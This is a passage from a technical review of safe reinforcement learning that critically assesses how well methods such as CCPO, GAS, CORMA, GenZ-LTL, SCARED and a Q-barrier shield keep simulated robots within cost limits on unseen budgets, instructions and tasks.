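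$$Q(s,a \mid d) = \psi(s,a)^{\top} z(d),$$

where $\psi$ describes the situation and the action, and $z$ depends only on the budget. If $z$ changes smoothly, its values at 20, 40 and 60 give a reasonable estimate at 30.

The second part uses these predictions to work out a better way of acting at each of many budgets:

$$q(a \mid s,d) \propto \pi(a \mid s,d)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_r(s,a \mid d) - \lambda_d\, Q_c(s,a \mid d)}{\eta_d}\right).$$

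Here $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ are the predicted reward and cost, $\lambda_d$ is the weight on cost, which is generally higher when the cost limit is tight, and $\eta_d$ controls how far the new behaviour may move from the old. The algorithm finds $\lambda_d$ and $\eta_d$ by solving an optimisation problem for each cost limit, then trains one network to imitate the results.

The network therefore trains on budgets at which no robot collected data. In this paper, an "unseen" budget is one that was absent from data collection. The policy may have received it as an input during training, so this is a weaker sense of "unseen" than most readers would assume.

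Yao and colleagues tested the policy at cost limits from 10 to 70 in steps of 5. The new limits between 20 and 60 test interpolation within the data, while 10, 15, 65 and 70 test extrapolation beyond it. The five tasks come from Bullet-Safety-Gym, where simulated robots run between boundaries or circle inside a safe region. The table gives the excess cost at unseen limits, averaged over five seeds with 50 episodes each.

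| Task | CCPO | Budget added to the observations | Mixture of PPO-Lag policies | Mixture of TRPO-Lag policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 0.83 | 6.29 | 3.40 | 5.59 |
| Car-Circle | 1.49 | 12.74 | 11.07 | 9.14 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.47 | 14.97 | 0.21 | 7.23 |
| Drone-Run | 0.33 | 9.96 | 11.18 | 60.39 |
| Ant-Run | 3.25 | 7.76 | 6.73 | 0.03 |

The second column of results comes from a Lagrangian method that receives the budget as an extra observation and trains only at the three budgets. On these tasks, just adding the budget to the inputs was not enough.

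The mixtures combine the actions of two policies trained at the nearest budgets. For a budget of 30, the policies for 20 and 40 get equal weight, and for a budget of 10 they get weights of 1.5 and −0.5. Averaging actions can be dangerous, because if one policy passes a hazard on the left and the other on the right, the average may drive straight into it. Training at six budgets instead of three reduced the TRPO-Lag mixture's average excess cost on four tasks only from 16.7 to 12.5, while CCPO's was 0.7 with three budgets.

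CCPO had the lowest excess cost on three of the five tasks. On Drone-Circle, the PPO-Lag mixture had a lower excess cost but only about half the return. On Ant-Run, the TRPO-Lag mixture stayed almost entirely within its cost limits and lost less than a tenth of the return, so it looks like the safer choice there.

Plots of the full sweep show CCPO's cost and return changing smoothly with the budget, which is good evidence that the policy actually responds to the budget. The averages are less informative because they pool tight budgets with loose ones. On Ball-Circle, they are also inconsistent with the listed budgets. CCPO's excess cost averages 0.83 at unseen budgets and 0.59 over all budgets, but if ten of the 13 budgets are unseen, the overall average can't be below 0.64. The two averages must therefore cover different budgets from the ones listed.

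### Learning from recorded episodes

Offline methods learn only from recorded episodes. A large dataset covers many levels of cost, so it can teach one policy to act under many different cost limits. CDT learns what recorded robots did when they went on to earn a given return at a given cost, so the user has to request both numbers. If the user requests a return of 30 at a cost of 5 and no recorded episode comes close, CDT has no rule for choosing between a lower return and a higher cost.

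*GAS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds two networks that estimate the highest return achievable within the budget and the corresponding cost. The policy receives these estimates alongside the user's request. The return estimates are near the top of the recorded returns but below the very best, which may have been due to luck. GAS also cuts the records into shorter segments so that it can learn from good parts of mediocre episodes.

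Liu and colleagues set budgets as percentages of the highest cost in each dataset. "Tight" budgets are 10%, 20% and 30%, and "loose" budgets are 70%, 80% and 90%. The table shows averages over eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks. Return is relative to the best recorded episode, and cost is a fraction of the budget, so a cost above 1 exceeds the limit.

| Method | Tight: return | Tight: cost | Loose: return | Loose: cost |
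|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAS | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| CDT | 0.67 | 1.12 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| CCAC | 0.55 | 1.31 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| FISOR | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.03 |

FISOR, which aims for strict constraint satisfaction, is a real case of the cautious policy in the invented sweep. Its return is the same under tight and loose budgets on every one of the eight tasks. It passes at both settings, but this is no evidence that it can adjust to a budget. (The paper's own average for FISOR's cost under tight budgets is 0.03, but the eight entries average 0.08.)

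CDT exceeded the tight budgets on eight of 12 tasks, including four more from Safety-Gymnasium, and GAS exceeded them on none. *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports in its abstract that its method, CCAC, significantly outperforms earlier methods at learning adaptive, safe policies. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, CCAC exceeded the tight budgets on seven of the 12 tasks. Researchers usually run the competing methods themselves, and reversals like this are a reason to give more weight to comparisons by people who have no method of their own to promote.

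Liu and colleagues also tested budgets from 10% to 90% in steps of 10 points. GAS's cost stayed below the budget, and its return rose as the budget loosened. CDT exceeded some budgets, mostly below 30%, and was too conservative at loose ones. This is much better evidence than a result at one budget, but the researchers also set the target return by hand for each budget, so the policy might have been following the target return instead of the budget. On BallRun, for example, the target rose from 420 at the tightest budget to 1,200 at the loosest.

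A second test, which raises the target return while holding the budget at 20%, partly rules this out. GAS stayed within the budget, so a high target doesn't make it behave unsafely. The reverse test, with a fixed target and a changing budget, would complete the argument.

On CarRun, loosening the cost limit raises GAS's average cost about tenfold, from about 2 to about 22, but doesn't improve its return. The return is 0.99 under both tight and loose limits.

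These budgets are also new only in a limited sense. In training, GAS pairs each recorded segment with a budget drawn at random between that segment's actual cost and the maximum. A segment with a cost of 20 can therefore serve as an example for any budget from 20 to the maximum, and the sweep lies well inside the training range. "Zero-shot" here means that one trained policy works for many budgets without retraining, which is useful but isn't evidence of how the policy handles unfamiliar budgets.

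### Several budgets at once

Real systems usually have more than one limit. *CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated robots with up to three budgets, covering collisions or boundary crossings, driving too fast and driving too slowly. The low-speed limit is a good addition because it prevents a robot from scoring well on safety by standing still.

CORMA has a separate network for each constraint, which predicts a realistic return given that constraint's remaining budget. Another network, the router, weights each prediction according to the current situation. The system combines the predictions into one target return and passes it, with the remaining budgets, to a network that outputs the action. To score a policy, Ni and colleagues divide each cost by its budget and take the largest result. A score above 1 means the policy broke at least one limit.

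They measure how new a combination of $N$ budgets is by its distance from the nearest combination in the training data:

$$\min_{d'} \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{d_i - d_i'}{d_i'}\right)^2}.$$

A distance of up to 5% counts as a slight shift, up to 10% as moderate and up to 15% as severe, though most people would not call a 15% change severe. If all three training budgets were 25, a slight shift could lower each to 23.75, or lower one to about 22.8 and leave the other two unchanged.

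The main zero-shot test covers nine tasks with three budgets each. Ni and colleagues state that all the new combinations come from the slight-shift region.

| Method | Average return | Average worst cost (limit 1) | Tasks within all limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, adapted to several budgets | 85.2 | 1.85 | 0 of 9 |
| CORMA without the constraint networks | 82.1 | 1.48 | 2 of 9 |
| CORMA with a Transformer choosing actions | 81.9 | 1.20 | 3 of 9 |
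| CORMA | 82.4 | 0.97 | 9 of 9 |

CORMA is clearly the best of the four, but the test provides little evidence of whether it responds to new budgets. If a policy's worst cost is 94% of its budget and all the budgets then fall by 5%, the policy can ignore the change and still pass, because its worst cost is now 0.94/0.95, or about 99%, of the new budget.

CDT was also already failing at budget combinations from the training data, so poor generalisation isn't the main cause of its failures. On the eight tasks for which the paper reports both results, its average score was 1.44 at those combinations and 1.89 at new ones. In the task where a car drives to goals, the score rose from 1.22 to 2.50. The changes in the budgets are too small to explain that rise by themselves, so either CDT is extremely sensitive to its inputs or the two tests differed in some other way.

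CORMA's results on familiar budgets are also a reason to be cautious about the perfect score. Across three tasks with five known combinations each, CORMA met all the limits in 11 of 15 cases. The zero-shot table gives one average per task, which can hide failures at individual combinations. For one of the three tasks, a car driving in circles, the five detailed scores average 1.00, but the paper's summary table gives 0.97. CORMA's average costs are also so close to the limit that many single episodes probably exceed it.

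The paper reports results for larger shifts only with a drone flying in circles. CORMA kept all three costs within budget even in the severe region, while the other methods' violations grew. This result is more informative than the nine-task result, but it covers only one task.

In a harder test of generalisation in the same paper, Ni and colleagues deleted every recorded episode that met all the target budgets at once. The remaining data included episodes with few collisions and others at a suitable speed, but none with both. CORMA met the limits on all 12 tasks, with scores from 0.93 to 0.98, while CDT met them on one. CORMA had to combine behaviour that no single episode contained, so this result is better evidence that it generalises than the results with slightly shifted budgets.

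### Instructions in temporal logic

A budget can only say how much harm is acceptable. An operator may also want to say what to do, in what order, and what to avoid in the meantime. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is a formal language for such instructions. It builds formulas from basic facts, such as "the robot is in region A", using "not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\land$), "or" ($\lor$), "eventually" ($\mathsf{F}$), "always" ($\mathsf{G}$) and "until" ($\mathsf{U}$). Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ stand for being in regions A, B and C. The instruction "reach A, then B, and never touch C" becomes

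$$\mathsf{F}(a \land \mathsf{F}\, b)\ \land\ \mathsf{G}\,\neg c.$$

The formula specifies details that English leaves open. Its first part requires the robot to be in A at some point and in B then or later. Its second part forbids C at every step, including after the robot has reached B. The robot may pass through B on the way to A, provided it returns to B afterwards. To forbid that, the operator would add $\neg b\ \mathsf{U}\ a$, meaning no B until A.

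Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, present GenZ-LTL, a method for following formulas that played no part in training. It relies on a standard conversion of a formula into a *Büchi automaton*, a diagram of stages with rules for moving between them. The robot satisfies the formula if its path through the diagram visits an accepting stage infinitely often. Assuming that the regions don't overlap, the example has three stages:

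| Stage | Reach | Avoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A not yet visited | A | C |
| 2. A visited, B still to come | B | C |
| 3. Both visited (accepting) | Nothing more | C |

Each row is a *reach-avoid subgoal*. GenZ-LTL trains one policy on subgoals of this kind, drawn at random from all the possible ones, and never trains on whole formulas. Given a new formula, it works as follows:

1. Convert the formula into an automaton.
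2. Search the diagram for routes that lead to an accepting stage and can return to it forever.
3. List the subgoals that would move the robot along such a route from its current stage, together with everything it must avoid.
4. Use the learned value functions to choose the most promising subgoal.
5. Act on that subgoal, and update the stage whenever the robot enters a relevant region.
6. If the robot does not reach the subgoal within a time limit, switch to another one if the formula offers an alternative.

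GenZ-LTL also simplifies what the policy observes. Suppose the robot has a distance sensor with 360 beams for each type of region, and each type is a combination of four basic facts. That gives 16 types and 5,760 readings. GenZ-LTL reduces these to two sets of 360, one for distances to the region the robot should reach and one for distances to the nearest thing it should avoid. The policy no longer receives the regions' labels, so "reach green, avoid blue" and "reach blue, avoid green" become the same kind of problem. Much of the generalisation therefore comes from this change of input rather than from what the network learns.

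### How GenZ-LTL treats safety

Touching C once makes the example formula false forever, so Guo and colleagues do not use a cost budget. They define a function $h(s)$ that is positive in unsafe states and zero or negative in safe ones, and they score a path by its highest value:

$$V_h = \max_t h(s_t).$$

Suppose $h$ is 0.3 metres minus the distance to C. If the robot's distances are 1.0, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.9 metres, the values of $h$ are −0.7, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.6. The maximum, 0.1, is above zero, so the path is unsafe even though the average is well below zero.

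If some policy can keep $V_h$ at or below zero from the current state, the training objective is for the robot to do so while reaching the subgoal quickly. Otherwise, the objective is to make the worst violation as small as possible, which is a sensible way to handle the impossible cases discussed earlier.

However, nobody knows in advance which states belong to which group. The practical algorithm therefore replaces the condition on each state with an average over sampled subgoals, states and actions, in an update similar to constrained policy optimisation. The constraint is "hard" in the ideal objective but only approximate in training. The method as described also has no shield to block unsafe actions at test time, so its safety on new formulas has to be tested by experiment.

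Guo and colleagues report that GenZ-LTL substantially outperformed earlier methods on unseen formulas in a set of navigation environments. To judge safety from such a test, a reader needs the violation rate and the length of the formulas as well as the success rate. If the robot has a 2% chance of a violation during each subgoal, independently of the others, the chance of at least one violation is about 4% for a formula with two subgoals and about 18% for one with ten.

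### What "arbitrary" leaves out

In this paper, training covers every type of subgoal, so a new formula is a new sequence of familiar types. Testing on new formulas is therefore closest to a test of new combinations. Success would not show that the policy can handle an unfamiliar type of subgoal, although the paper's title refers to generalisation to arbitrary formulas.

A policy can fail on a new instruction even when the subgoals in it are familiar. Suppose an instruction lets the robot cross C on its way to A but not afterwards, and there are two regions marked A. If C surrounds the nearer one, a robot that plans only for its current subgoal may drive there and then be unable to leave safely. Solving one subgoal at a time makes learning easier, but it does little to train the policy to finish each subgoal in a place from which it can safely reach the next.

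The set of symbols is also fixed, so if the robot has labels only for A, B and C, an operator can't ask it to avoid vases, however simple the formula. The simplified observations might make it easy to add a symbol, because the policy needs only distances to things it should reach or avoid, but someone would still have to supply a detector for vases.

GenZ-LTL also assumes that the labels are known and correct. If the camera system labels part of C as ordinary floor, the robot can satisfy the formula according to its labels and still drive into C. A new formula does not test new dynamics, such as a wet floor.

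The version of LTL that Guo and colleagues use can't express some safety requirements. It has no operator for "at the next step", so its formulas can't count steps. A formula can state "never enter a hazard", but not "spend at most 25 steps in hazards" unless the labels keep count. A robot that has to follow both kinds of requirement would need a formula and a cost limit as inputs, and a test of it would have to vary the two separately and together.

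## Tests that allow adaptation

An operator can give the wheeled robot a new cost limit, but often nobody can tell it how much grip a floor has or where the hazards are. The robot then has to learn these things by acting, and may learn some of them through collisions. It can use the experience to update its policy's parameters, or keep the parameters fixed and rely on its recorded history.

### Updating the parameters

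*MESA* (2021), described earlier, was an early attempt at safe adaptation. According to *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, it pairs its adapted safety critic with a recovery policy to reduce violations while the agent learns.

Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *A CMDP-within-Online Framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks that arrive one at a time, each modelled as a constrained MDP (CMDP). On each task, the agent runs CRPO, which alternates between raising reward and lowering cost. A second algorithm then adjusts the learning rate and moves the starting policy for the next task towards the policy just learned, giving more weight to states which that policy visited often. The weighting matters in Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice, because the holes move between tasks. A policy that always crosses on the left has learned little about the right, so an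 unweighted average of past policies would mix good decisions with nearly random ones.

Khattar and colleagues compared their starting policy with several others, including a random one and the average of past policies, using ten runs each. On loosely related tasks in Frozen Lake and in Acrobot, where the agent swings a two-link arm, their starting policy reached higher rewards and lower violations sooner. The plots compare violations with a threshold averaged over tasks, so a curve below the line could still hide a violation on one task. The paper's formal measure of violations has a similar weakness because it averages how far each task's returned policy is above or below the limit. Being 10 over on one task and 10 under on another therefore gives zero. The measure also leaves out harm done before the algorithm returns a policy.

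Cho and Sun put the constraint into every update. On a new task, their method moves from the current parameters $\phi_k$ to

$$\phi_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\phi}\ g^{\top}(\phi-\phi_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\phi-\phi_k\rVert^2 \le \delta, \quad b + a^{\top}(\phi-\phi_k) \le 0.$$

Here $g$ and $a$ describe how return and cost change with the parameters, $b$ is the current cost minus the limit, and $\delta$ restricts the step size. If no permitted step satisfies the cost condition, the update just lowers the cost as far as it can. For example, if the wheeled robot has a cost of 14 against a limit of 10, and one step can lower the cost by at most 2, it needs two updates, and would run one batch of episodes at a cost of 14 and another at 12 before reaching the limit.

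Training applies five of these updates to each of five tasks, then improves the shared starting point by differentiating through those updates. The software for this differentiation cannot handle large networks, so Cho and Sun used two layers of 32 and 16 units. They also measured step size by how far the parameters moved instead of how much the policy's behaviour changed, and they acknowledge that this can undermine the method's guarantee of steady improvement.

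Their test tasks lie almost entirely outside the training ranges, which is unusual in this literature.

| Task family | What varies | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | Radius of the circle | 1.0–1.5 | 2.0–2.5 |
| | Wall distance as a fraction of the radius | 0.65–0.75 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Car-Circle-Hazard | Radius of the circle | 0.7–1.0 | 1.2–1.5 |
| | Number of hazards | 3–7 | 7–12 |
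| Point-Button | Numbers of buttons and of hazards | 3–6 | 6–10 |
| | Range in which objects appear | 1.75–2.0 | 2.5–3.0 |

In Car-Circle-Hazard, the cost limit also falls from 10 to 5. Point-Button is a milder test than it looks. At the midpoints of the ranges, the test has 78% more hazards than training but about 2.15 times the area, so the map is slightly less crowded.

With three seeds, the adapted policies stayed within the cost limits on the new tasks, while ordinary constrained policy optimisation was unstable and a method that ignored cost exceeded the limits. This is good evidence that the final policies can be safe well outside the training range. It is weaker evidence about the adaptation itself, because the test curves plot cost against training iterations and do not separate the first batch of episodes on a new task from the episodes after the updates.

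Other papers call Xu and Zhu's formula-based method, described earlier, SafeMeta. Several of them tried to use it for comparison, with very different results.

### Estimating the task with fixed parameters

Li and colleagues argue that updating parameters is an inefficient way to adapt, partly because it doesn't represent the agent's uncertainty about its task. Their method keeps the parameters fixed and uses the history to estimate which task the agent faces. It then estimates the probability that the agent will never enter an unsafe state if it takes a given action and continues with a given policy. If this probability is below $1-\delta$, a separate safety policy chooses the action instead.

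Suppose the wheeled robot starts with a 2% estimated probability that the floor is wet. Driving fast is always safe on a dry floor and safe 40% of the time on a wet one, so the overall probability of safety is 98.8%. This is above the filter's 95% threshold, so the robot may drive fast. Then it slides a little, which happens 80% of the time on wet floors and 10% of the time on dry ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a wet floor rises to 14%, the probability of safety drops to 91.6%, and the filter blocks driving fast. The real system approximates these calculations with neural networks.

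Li and colleagues tested the method on two families of tasks with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. In the first, the robot has to run forwards or backwards at a speed of no more than 6. The same two tasks appear in training and testing, so none is held out. In the second family, the robot has to match a target speed between 0 and 3 without exceeding 1.5. The 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks all come from the same range, so this family tests interpolation.

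The proposed method kept the number of unsafe steps near zero with a competitive return. PEARL, an adaptive method that does not account for safety, had severe violations. Adding a Lagrangian penalty to PEARL reduced them, but not to near zero. The results cover three seeds.

However, the speed limit is the same on every task within a family. A policy that never exceeds 1.5 is safe on all 30 test tasks, even if it has no information about its target speed. The robot needs its history to earn a good return, but not to stay safe. The SafeVelocity benchmarks, introduced earlier, are a better test of safe adaptation because they vary the speed limit and hide it from the robot.

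### SCARED: one multiplier for many episodes

*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* introduces SCARED (Safe Contextual Adaptive Reinforcement via Exact-penalty Dual). The method trains a Transformer to act on a history that spans many episodes, under the per-episode budget described earlier.

Moeini and colleagues reject the obvious Lagrangian approach, a separate multiplier for each episode, because the number of episodes would have to be fixed in advance, and multipliers for later episodes would get fewer updates if some training runs were short. With a single ordinary multiplier, unused budget in some episodes can offset a violation in another. For example, if the budget is 10 and the expected costs of three episodes are 16, 7 and 4, the differences from the budget are +6, −3 and −6. These add up to −3, even though the first episode is over budget.

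SCARED uses one multiplier but counts only the violations. Write $g_k = \mathbb{E}[C_k] - d$ for the expected overshoot in episode $k$, and $G(\tau_k)$ for the return. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k} G(\tau_k)\Big] - \lambda \sum_{k} \max(0, g_k),$$

and the multiplier then changes according to the worst episode:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta \max_k g_k\big).$$

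In the example, the penalty is $6\lambda$ and the multiplier rises by $6\eta$.

The practical algorithm uses the actual costs of recorded episodes instead of expected costs. It penalises actions from episodes that exceeded the budget, and adjusts $\lambda$ according to the highest-cost episode in each history. This is stricter than the stated constraint. If a policy's cost averages 8 but varies by a few points, at least one of 50 episodes will probably exceed a budget of 10, and $\lambda$ will tend to rise even though the expected cost is within it.

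The policy got 50 episodes on each SafeDarkRoom map and 20 episodes of up to 75 steps on each task in the other four benchmarks. On average, return rose and cost fell over successive episodes on all five benchmarks, both on the maps with goals and obstacles shifted towards the edges and on the held-out speeds within the training range. Safe AD, the algorithm-distillation method described earlier, improved more slowly on SafeDarkRoom. On the Point and Car navigation tasks, its return rose but its cost did not fall, and on Ant its return fell and its cost rose.

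SCARED also achieved a higher return when its budget was higher. The highest episode cost on a task stayed close to the budget, and nearly all episodes were within it, as one would expect from an algorithm that trains against the worst episode.

### The Q-barrier shield

SCARED receives the remaining budget as an input, but nothing checks its actions before it takes them. Kwon and colleagues add a shield that compares the remaining budget $B$ with $\hat{Q}(a)$, the predicted cost of the rest of the episode if the robot takes action $a$. The difference, $B - \hat{Q}(a)$, is the Q-barrier. The shield multiplies the action's probability by

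$$e^{-\max(0,\ \hat{Q}(a)-B)}$$

and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the robot has 4 units of budget left, an action with a predicted cost of 3 keeps its full weight, while one with a predicted cost of 6 keeps about 14%. With 10 units left, the shield leaves both alone.

The prediction is the highest of four networks' estimates, which makes the shield more cautious when the estimates differ. For robots with continuous actions, the shield samples eight candidates from the policy and chooses among them using the same penalty. The parameters are fixed during the test. The deployed version is looser than the formula because it first multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25, or by 1.5 on Point and Car. With 8 units left, it penalises actions only when their predicted cost exceeds 10, or 12 on Point and Car.

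The table compares SCARED with and without the shield on 100 test tasks per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Episodes included | SCARED: return | With shield: return | SCARED: cost | With shield: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | All | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.66 | 0.87 |
| Ant | All | 247.8 | 324.4 | 1.34 | 0.34 |
| HalfCheetah | All | 252.8 | 154.3 | 1.84 | 0.35 |
| Point | From the third | – | – | 4.00 | 2.99 |
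| Car | From the second | – | – | 2.95 | 2.37 |

On SafeDarkRoom and Ant, returns were higher and costs were much lower. On HalfCheetah, the shield cut the cost by 81% but also reduced the return by 39%. In about 20% of decisions there, no candidate passed the check, and sampling more candidates barely helped.

The figures for Point and Car leave out the first episodes, when the shielded policy had higher costs than SCARED. A separate test that varied the budget included every episode, and there the shield reduced average cost by only 2.1% on Point and 1.0% on Car, compared with 25% and 20% in the later episodes. If the two tests are comparable, the extra cost at the start cancelled out nearly all of the later reduction. The shield still raised total return, by 36% on Point and 10% on Car, which may make the higher early costs acceptable if they represent motor wear, but not if they represent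 collisions with people.

Some of the improvement comes from training rather than from the shield. The new version trains extra networks to predict what happens next, which changes how the policy represents its history. On SafeDarkRoom, this training without the shield raised the return from 0.625 to 0.808, about two-thirds of the full gain, but also raised the cost from 1.66 to 2.00. Adding the shield lowered the cost to 0.92 and raised the return to 0.898. The shield therefore seems to account for the lower cost, and the extra training for most of the higher return.

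Kwon and colleagues also compared the barrier with a rule that penalises predicted cost regardless of the remaining budget. They trained one policy with each rule, then varied the strength of the penalty in the test. At the normal strength, the barrier had a return of 0.769 and a cost of 1.75, against 0.633 and 1.83 for the simpler rule. At a tenth of that strength, when the rules hardly affect the choice of action, the returns were 0.780 and 0.647. The difference in return was almost as large as at normal strength, so it probably arose in training.

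### What a falling cost curve shows

A falling cost curve has at least two possible explanations besides the policy learning to avoid hazards.

A falling cost may mean that the policy has stopped doing the task. Kwon and colleagues ran the shielded Car policy for 100 episodes, although its training histories covered only about 20. Between episodes 20 and 50, its average cost fell from 1.45 to 0.20, but its return also fell, from 0.91 to 0.04, so it hardly ever reached the goal. On Point, the cost rose instead, from 1.7 at episode 20 to 11.5 at episode 100, while the return roughly halved. Good behaviour over 20 episodes is therefore weak evidence of how a robot will behave over months in one warehouse.

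Cost can also fall because the policy finishes sooner. In SafeDarkRoom, Point and Car, reaching the goal ends the episode. Suppose 25 obstacles are spread evenly over the 81 cells of a grid, and the agent learns the position of the goal but nothing about the obstacles. It hits an obstacle on about 31% of its steps, so if its episodes shorten from 30 steps to 8, its average cost falls from about 9.3 to 2.5. A plot of cost per step would help separate this effect from real avoidance, as would a test that keeps the goal in place but moves the obstacles halfway through.

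This second explanation does not apply to HalfCheetah, which has no goal position to reach. SCARED's return rose there while its cost fell, which makes it more likely that the policy makes at least some use of its history. But the policy might just settle on a speed that suits most tasks, regardless of its history.

Researchers can test for learning directly by changing the history. Here are invented results for the wheeled robot over ten episodes on one map.

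| History that the policy receives | Cost in episode 1 | Cost in episode 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 30 | 12 |
| None from earlier episodes | 30 | 30 |
| Episodes from a different map | 30 | 33 |
| Its own, with all recorded costs set to zero | 30 | 20 |

The robot does not improve without earlier episodes, so it must be using its history. Episodes from a different map make it slightly worse, which shows that the content of the history matters and not only its length. When the recorded costs are removed, the robot's cost still falls by 10 points, perhaps because it remembers the goals and takes shorter routes. The other 8 points of improvement depend on the recorded costs.

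In this last control, the history can show the robot driving through a hazard with zero recorded cost. Such a history is unlike anything in training, so the policy may behave strangely for that reason alone. Episodes from a different map are a better control because each one is realistic.

Shuffling the order of past episodes tests whether a policy depends on that order. Performance should hardly change if the policy relies on a record of obstacle positions, which is equally useful in any order. It may get worse if the policy has learned to continue a trend of improvement, as algorithm distillation encourages.

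The experiments with SCARED and the Q-barrier do not include these controls. The closest evidence is a comparison of context lengths on SafeDarkRoom, where SCARED did better with 1,500 steps than with 150 (about five full episodes). This is consistent with SCARED using older experience, but a policy built around a short context could be worse for other reasons.

The Q-barrier study shows how hard such comparisons are to interpret. At episode 10, a policy trained on 300-step histories had a lower cost than one trained on 1,500-step histories (1.1 against 2.4). By episode 50, its cost had risen to 4.7, while the other policy's had fallen to 0.6. The short-history policy seems to have failed because it had never trained on histories as long as those in the test. It didn't lack information, since both policies received up to 1,500 steps of history.

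Even a policy that passes every control starts with no experience of the new task, so its first episode is a zero-shot test and often the most dangerous episode. SCARED's cost curves include that episode but average over budgets from 1 to 10 in SafeDarkRoom, so an average cost of 4 could include many violations or few. Its plots of the highest episode cost against the budget are more informative, because the highest-cost episode will often be the first. A violation rate for the first episode alone would be even clearer.

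### Baselines that change between papers

A new method looks better if the methods it competes with perform badly, and safe meta-learning methods have done so for several reasons.

| Study | Treatment of earlier safe meta-learning methods |
|---|---|
| SCARED | SafeMeta had higher returns on the running tasks but did not reduce violations. MAML with a cost penalty failed to adapt safely on any benchmark. |
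| Q-barrier | SafeMeta had a higher total return than the shield on HalfCheetah, but an average cost of about 6 with a budget of 1. |
| Later distillation study | Both methods appear, with results from a preliminary study. |
| Li and colleagues | The comparison leaves out the methods of Khattar, Cho and Sun, and Xu and Zhu. |

Li and colleagues say they could not get satisfactory performance from the three methods within their budget of simulator interactions, and suggest that the methods may need too much data. A reader can't tell whether the methods were unsuitable or just needed more tuning.

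The SCARED study used Xu and Zhu's original code and tuned the competing methods, which is better than relying on default settings. The benchmarks still favour methods with a long memory. In SafeDarkRoom, an agent earns no reward until it finds a hidden goal. SafeMeta's formula depends on estimating which actions are better than average, which is impossible from a batch of episodes that never reach the goal. A policy with memory can at least keep track of where it has already searched.

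SafeMeta and SCARED may also adapt using different amounts of experience. SafeMeta's settings for SafeDarkRoom list a minimum batch of 500 steps, or about 17 full episodes. If each update uses that much data, one SafeMeta update is not equivalent to one more SCARED episode, and plotting both against the same axis would be misleading.

The paper concludes from the comparison that updating parameters without a history across episodes is not enough to control safety during exploration. The results support only the narrower claim that these two methods, with these settings, did not adapt safely on benchmarks designed for agents that learn from their history. Cho and Sun's method stayed within its safety limits on quite different tasks, where the robot could sense more of its surroundings.

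In the SCARED study's test, Safe AD received a target return of at most 1, even on the running tasks, where SCARED later earned about 250. Unless the study rescaled the returns, this target required Safe AD to do almost nothing. The Q-barrier study raised the maximum target on those tasks to 200, but Safe AD still performed poorly.

Kwon and colleagues then retrained Safe AD with the two-phase teacher described earlier, and its returns rose from below zero to about 207 on HalfCheetah and about 351 on Ant. This improvement shows that Safe AD's earlier failure was largely due to poor training data rather than a basic limit of algorithm distillation. It doesn't show that Safe AD now matches SCARED, because the studies' settings differ.

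### Independent tests

Minjae Kwon and Amir Moeini are lead authors on SCARED, the Q-barrier paper and the later distillation study, and Shangtong Zhang and Lu Feng are co-authors on all three. Each paper uses the five benchmarks that the SCARED paper introduced, or versions of them. A flaw in the benchmarks could therefore affect the good results in all three papers, so they are not independent confirmations.

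The group has still replicated some of its own work. The Q-barrier study tested SCARED again with target speeds from 0.5 to 2.0 times a reference speed, instead of 0.5 to 1.0, and with longer episodes on the running tasks. SCARED remained a strong method, so its success doesn't depend on one exact set of settings. The group also reported results that count against its own methods, including the collapse in long deployments and the improvement in a baseline it had previously beaten.

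Li and colleagues provide separate evidence that a policy with fixed parameters can achieve a good return with few violations. But they tested their own method on their own versions of the tasks, where safety didn't require adaptation, so their results don't confirm SCARED's.

Moeini and colleagues have released SCARED's code and benchmarks, which makes an outside test practical. Another group could keep the trained policies fixed, give them histories from other tasks, and report first-episode violations separately. It could then repeat the test on tasks the original team did not design, such as floors with hidden differences in grip. If SCARED's cost fell only when the history came from the floor being tested, that would be much stronger evidence of safe adaptation than another falling cost curve on the same five benchmarks.

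## What mathematical guarantees add

A theorem can cover every task in a family, or every policy that an algorithm will use while it adapts, before the robot moves, whereas a test covers only the policies that researchers run and the tasks they try. A theorem can also show that no algorithm could beat some limit, which experiments can't do. But its conclusion is guaranteed only when its assumptions hold, and on a real robot some of those are as hard to check as safety itself.

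### Bounds from the training tasks

The zero-failure bound described earlier needs tasks that played no part in training. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, get a bound from the training tasks themselves. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".)

The difficulty is that a policy may have memorised its training maps, which makes its training score too good. PAC-Bayes theory adds an allowance that depends on how far training has moved the policy from its starting point. It works with a probability distribution over policies. Researchers choose a distribution $P_0$ before they see the training maps, and training turns it into $P$. The robot then draws a policy at random from $P$ for each new map. Let $\hat{C}(P)$ be the average cost on $N$ training maps and $C(P)$ the average cost on new maps, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In a standard form of the bound,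 with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training maps,

$$C(P) \le \hat{C}(P) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}$, measures how far $P$ has moved from $P_0$. The allowance grows with that distance and shrinks as the number of maps increases.

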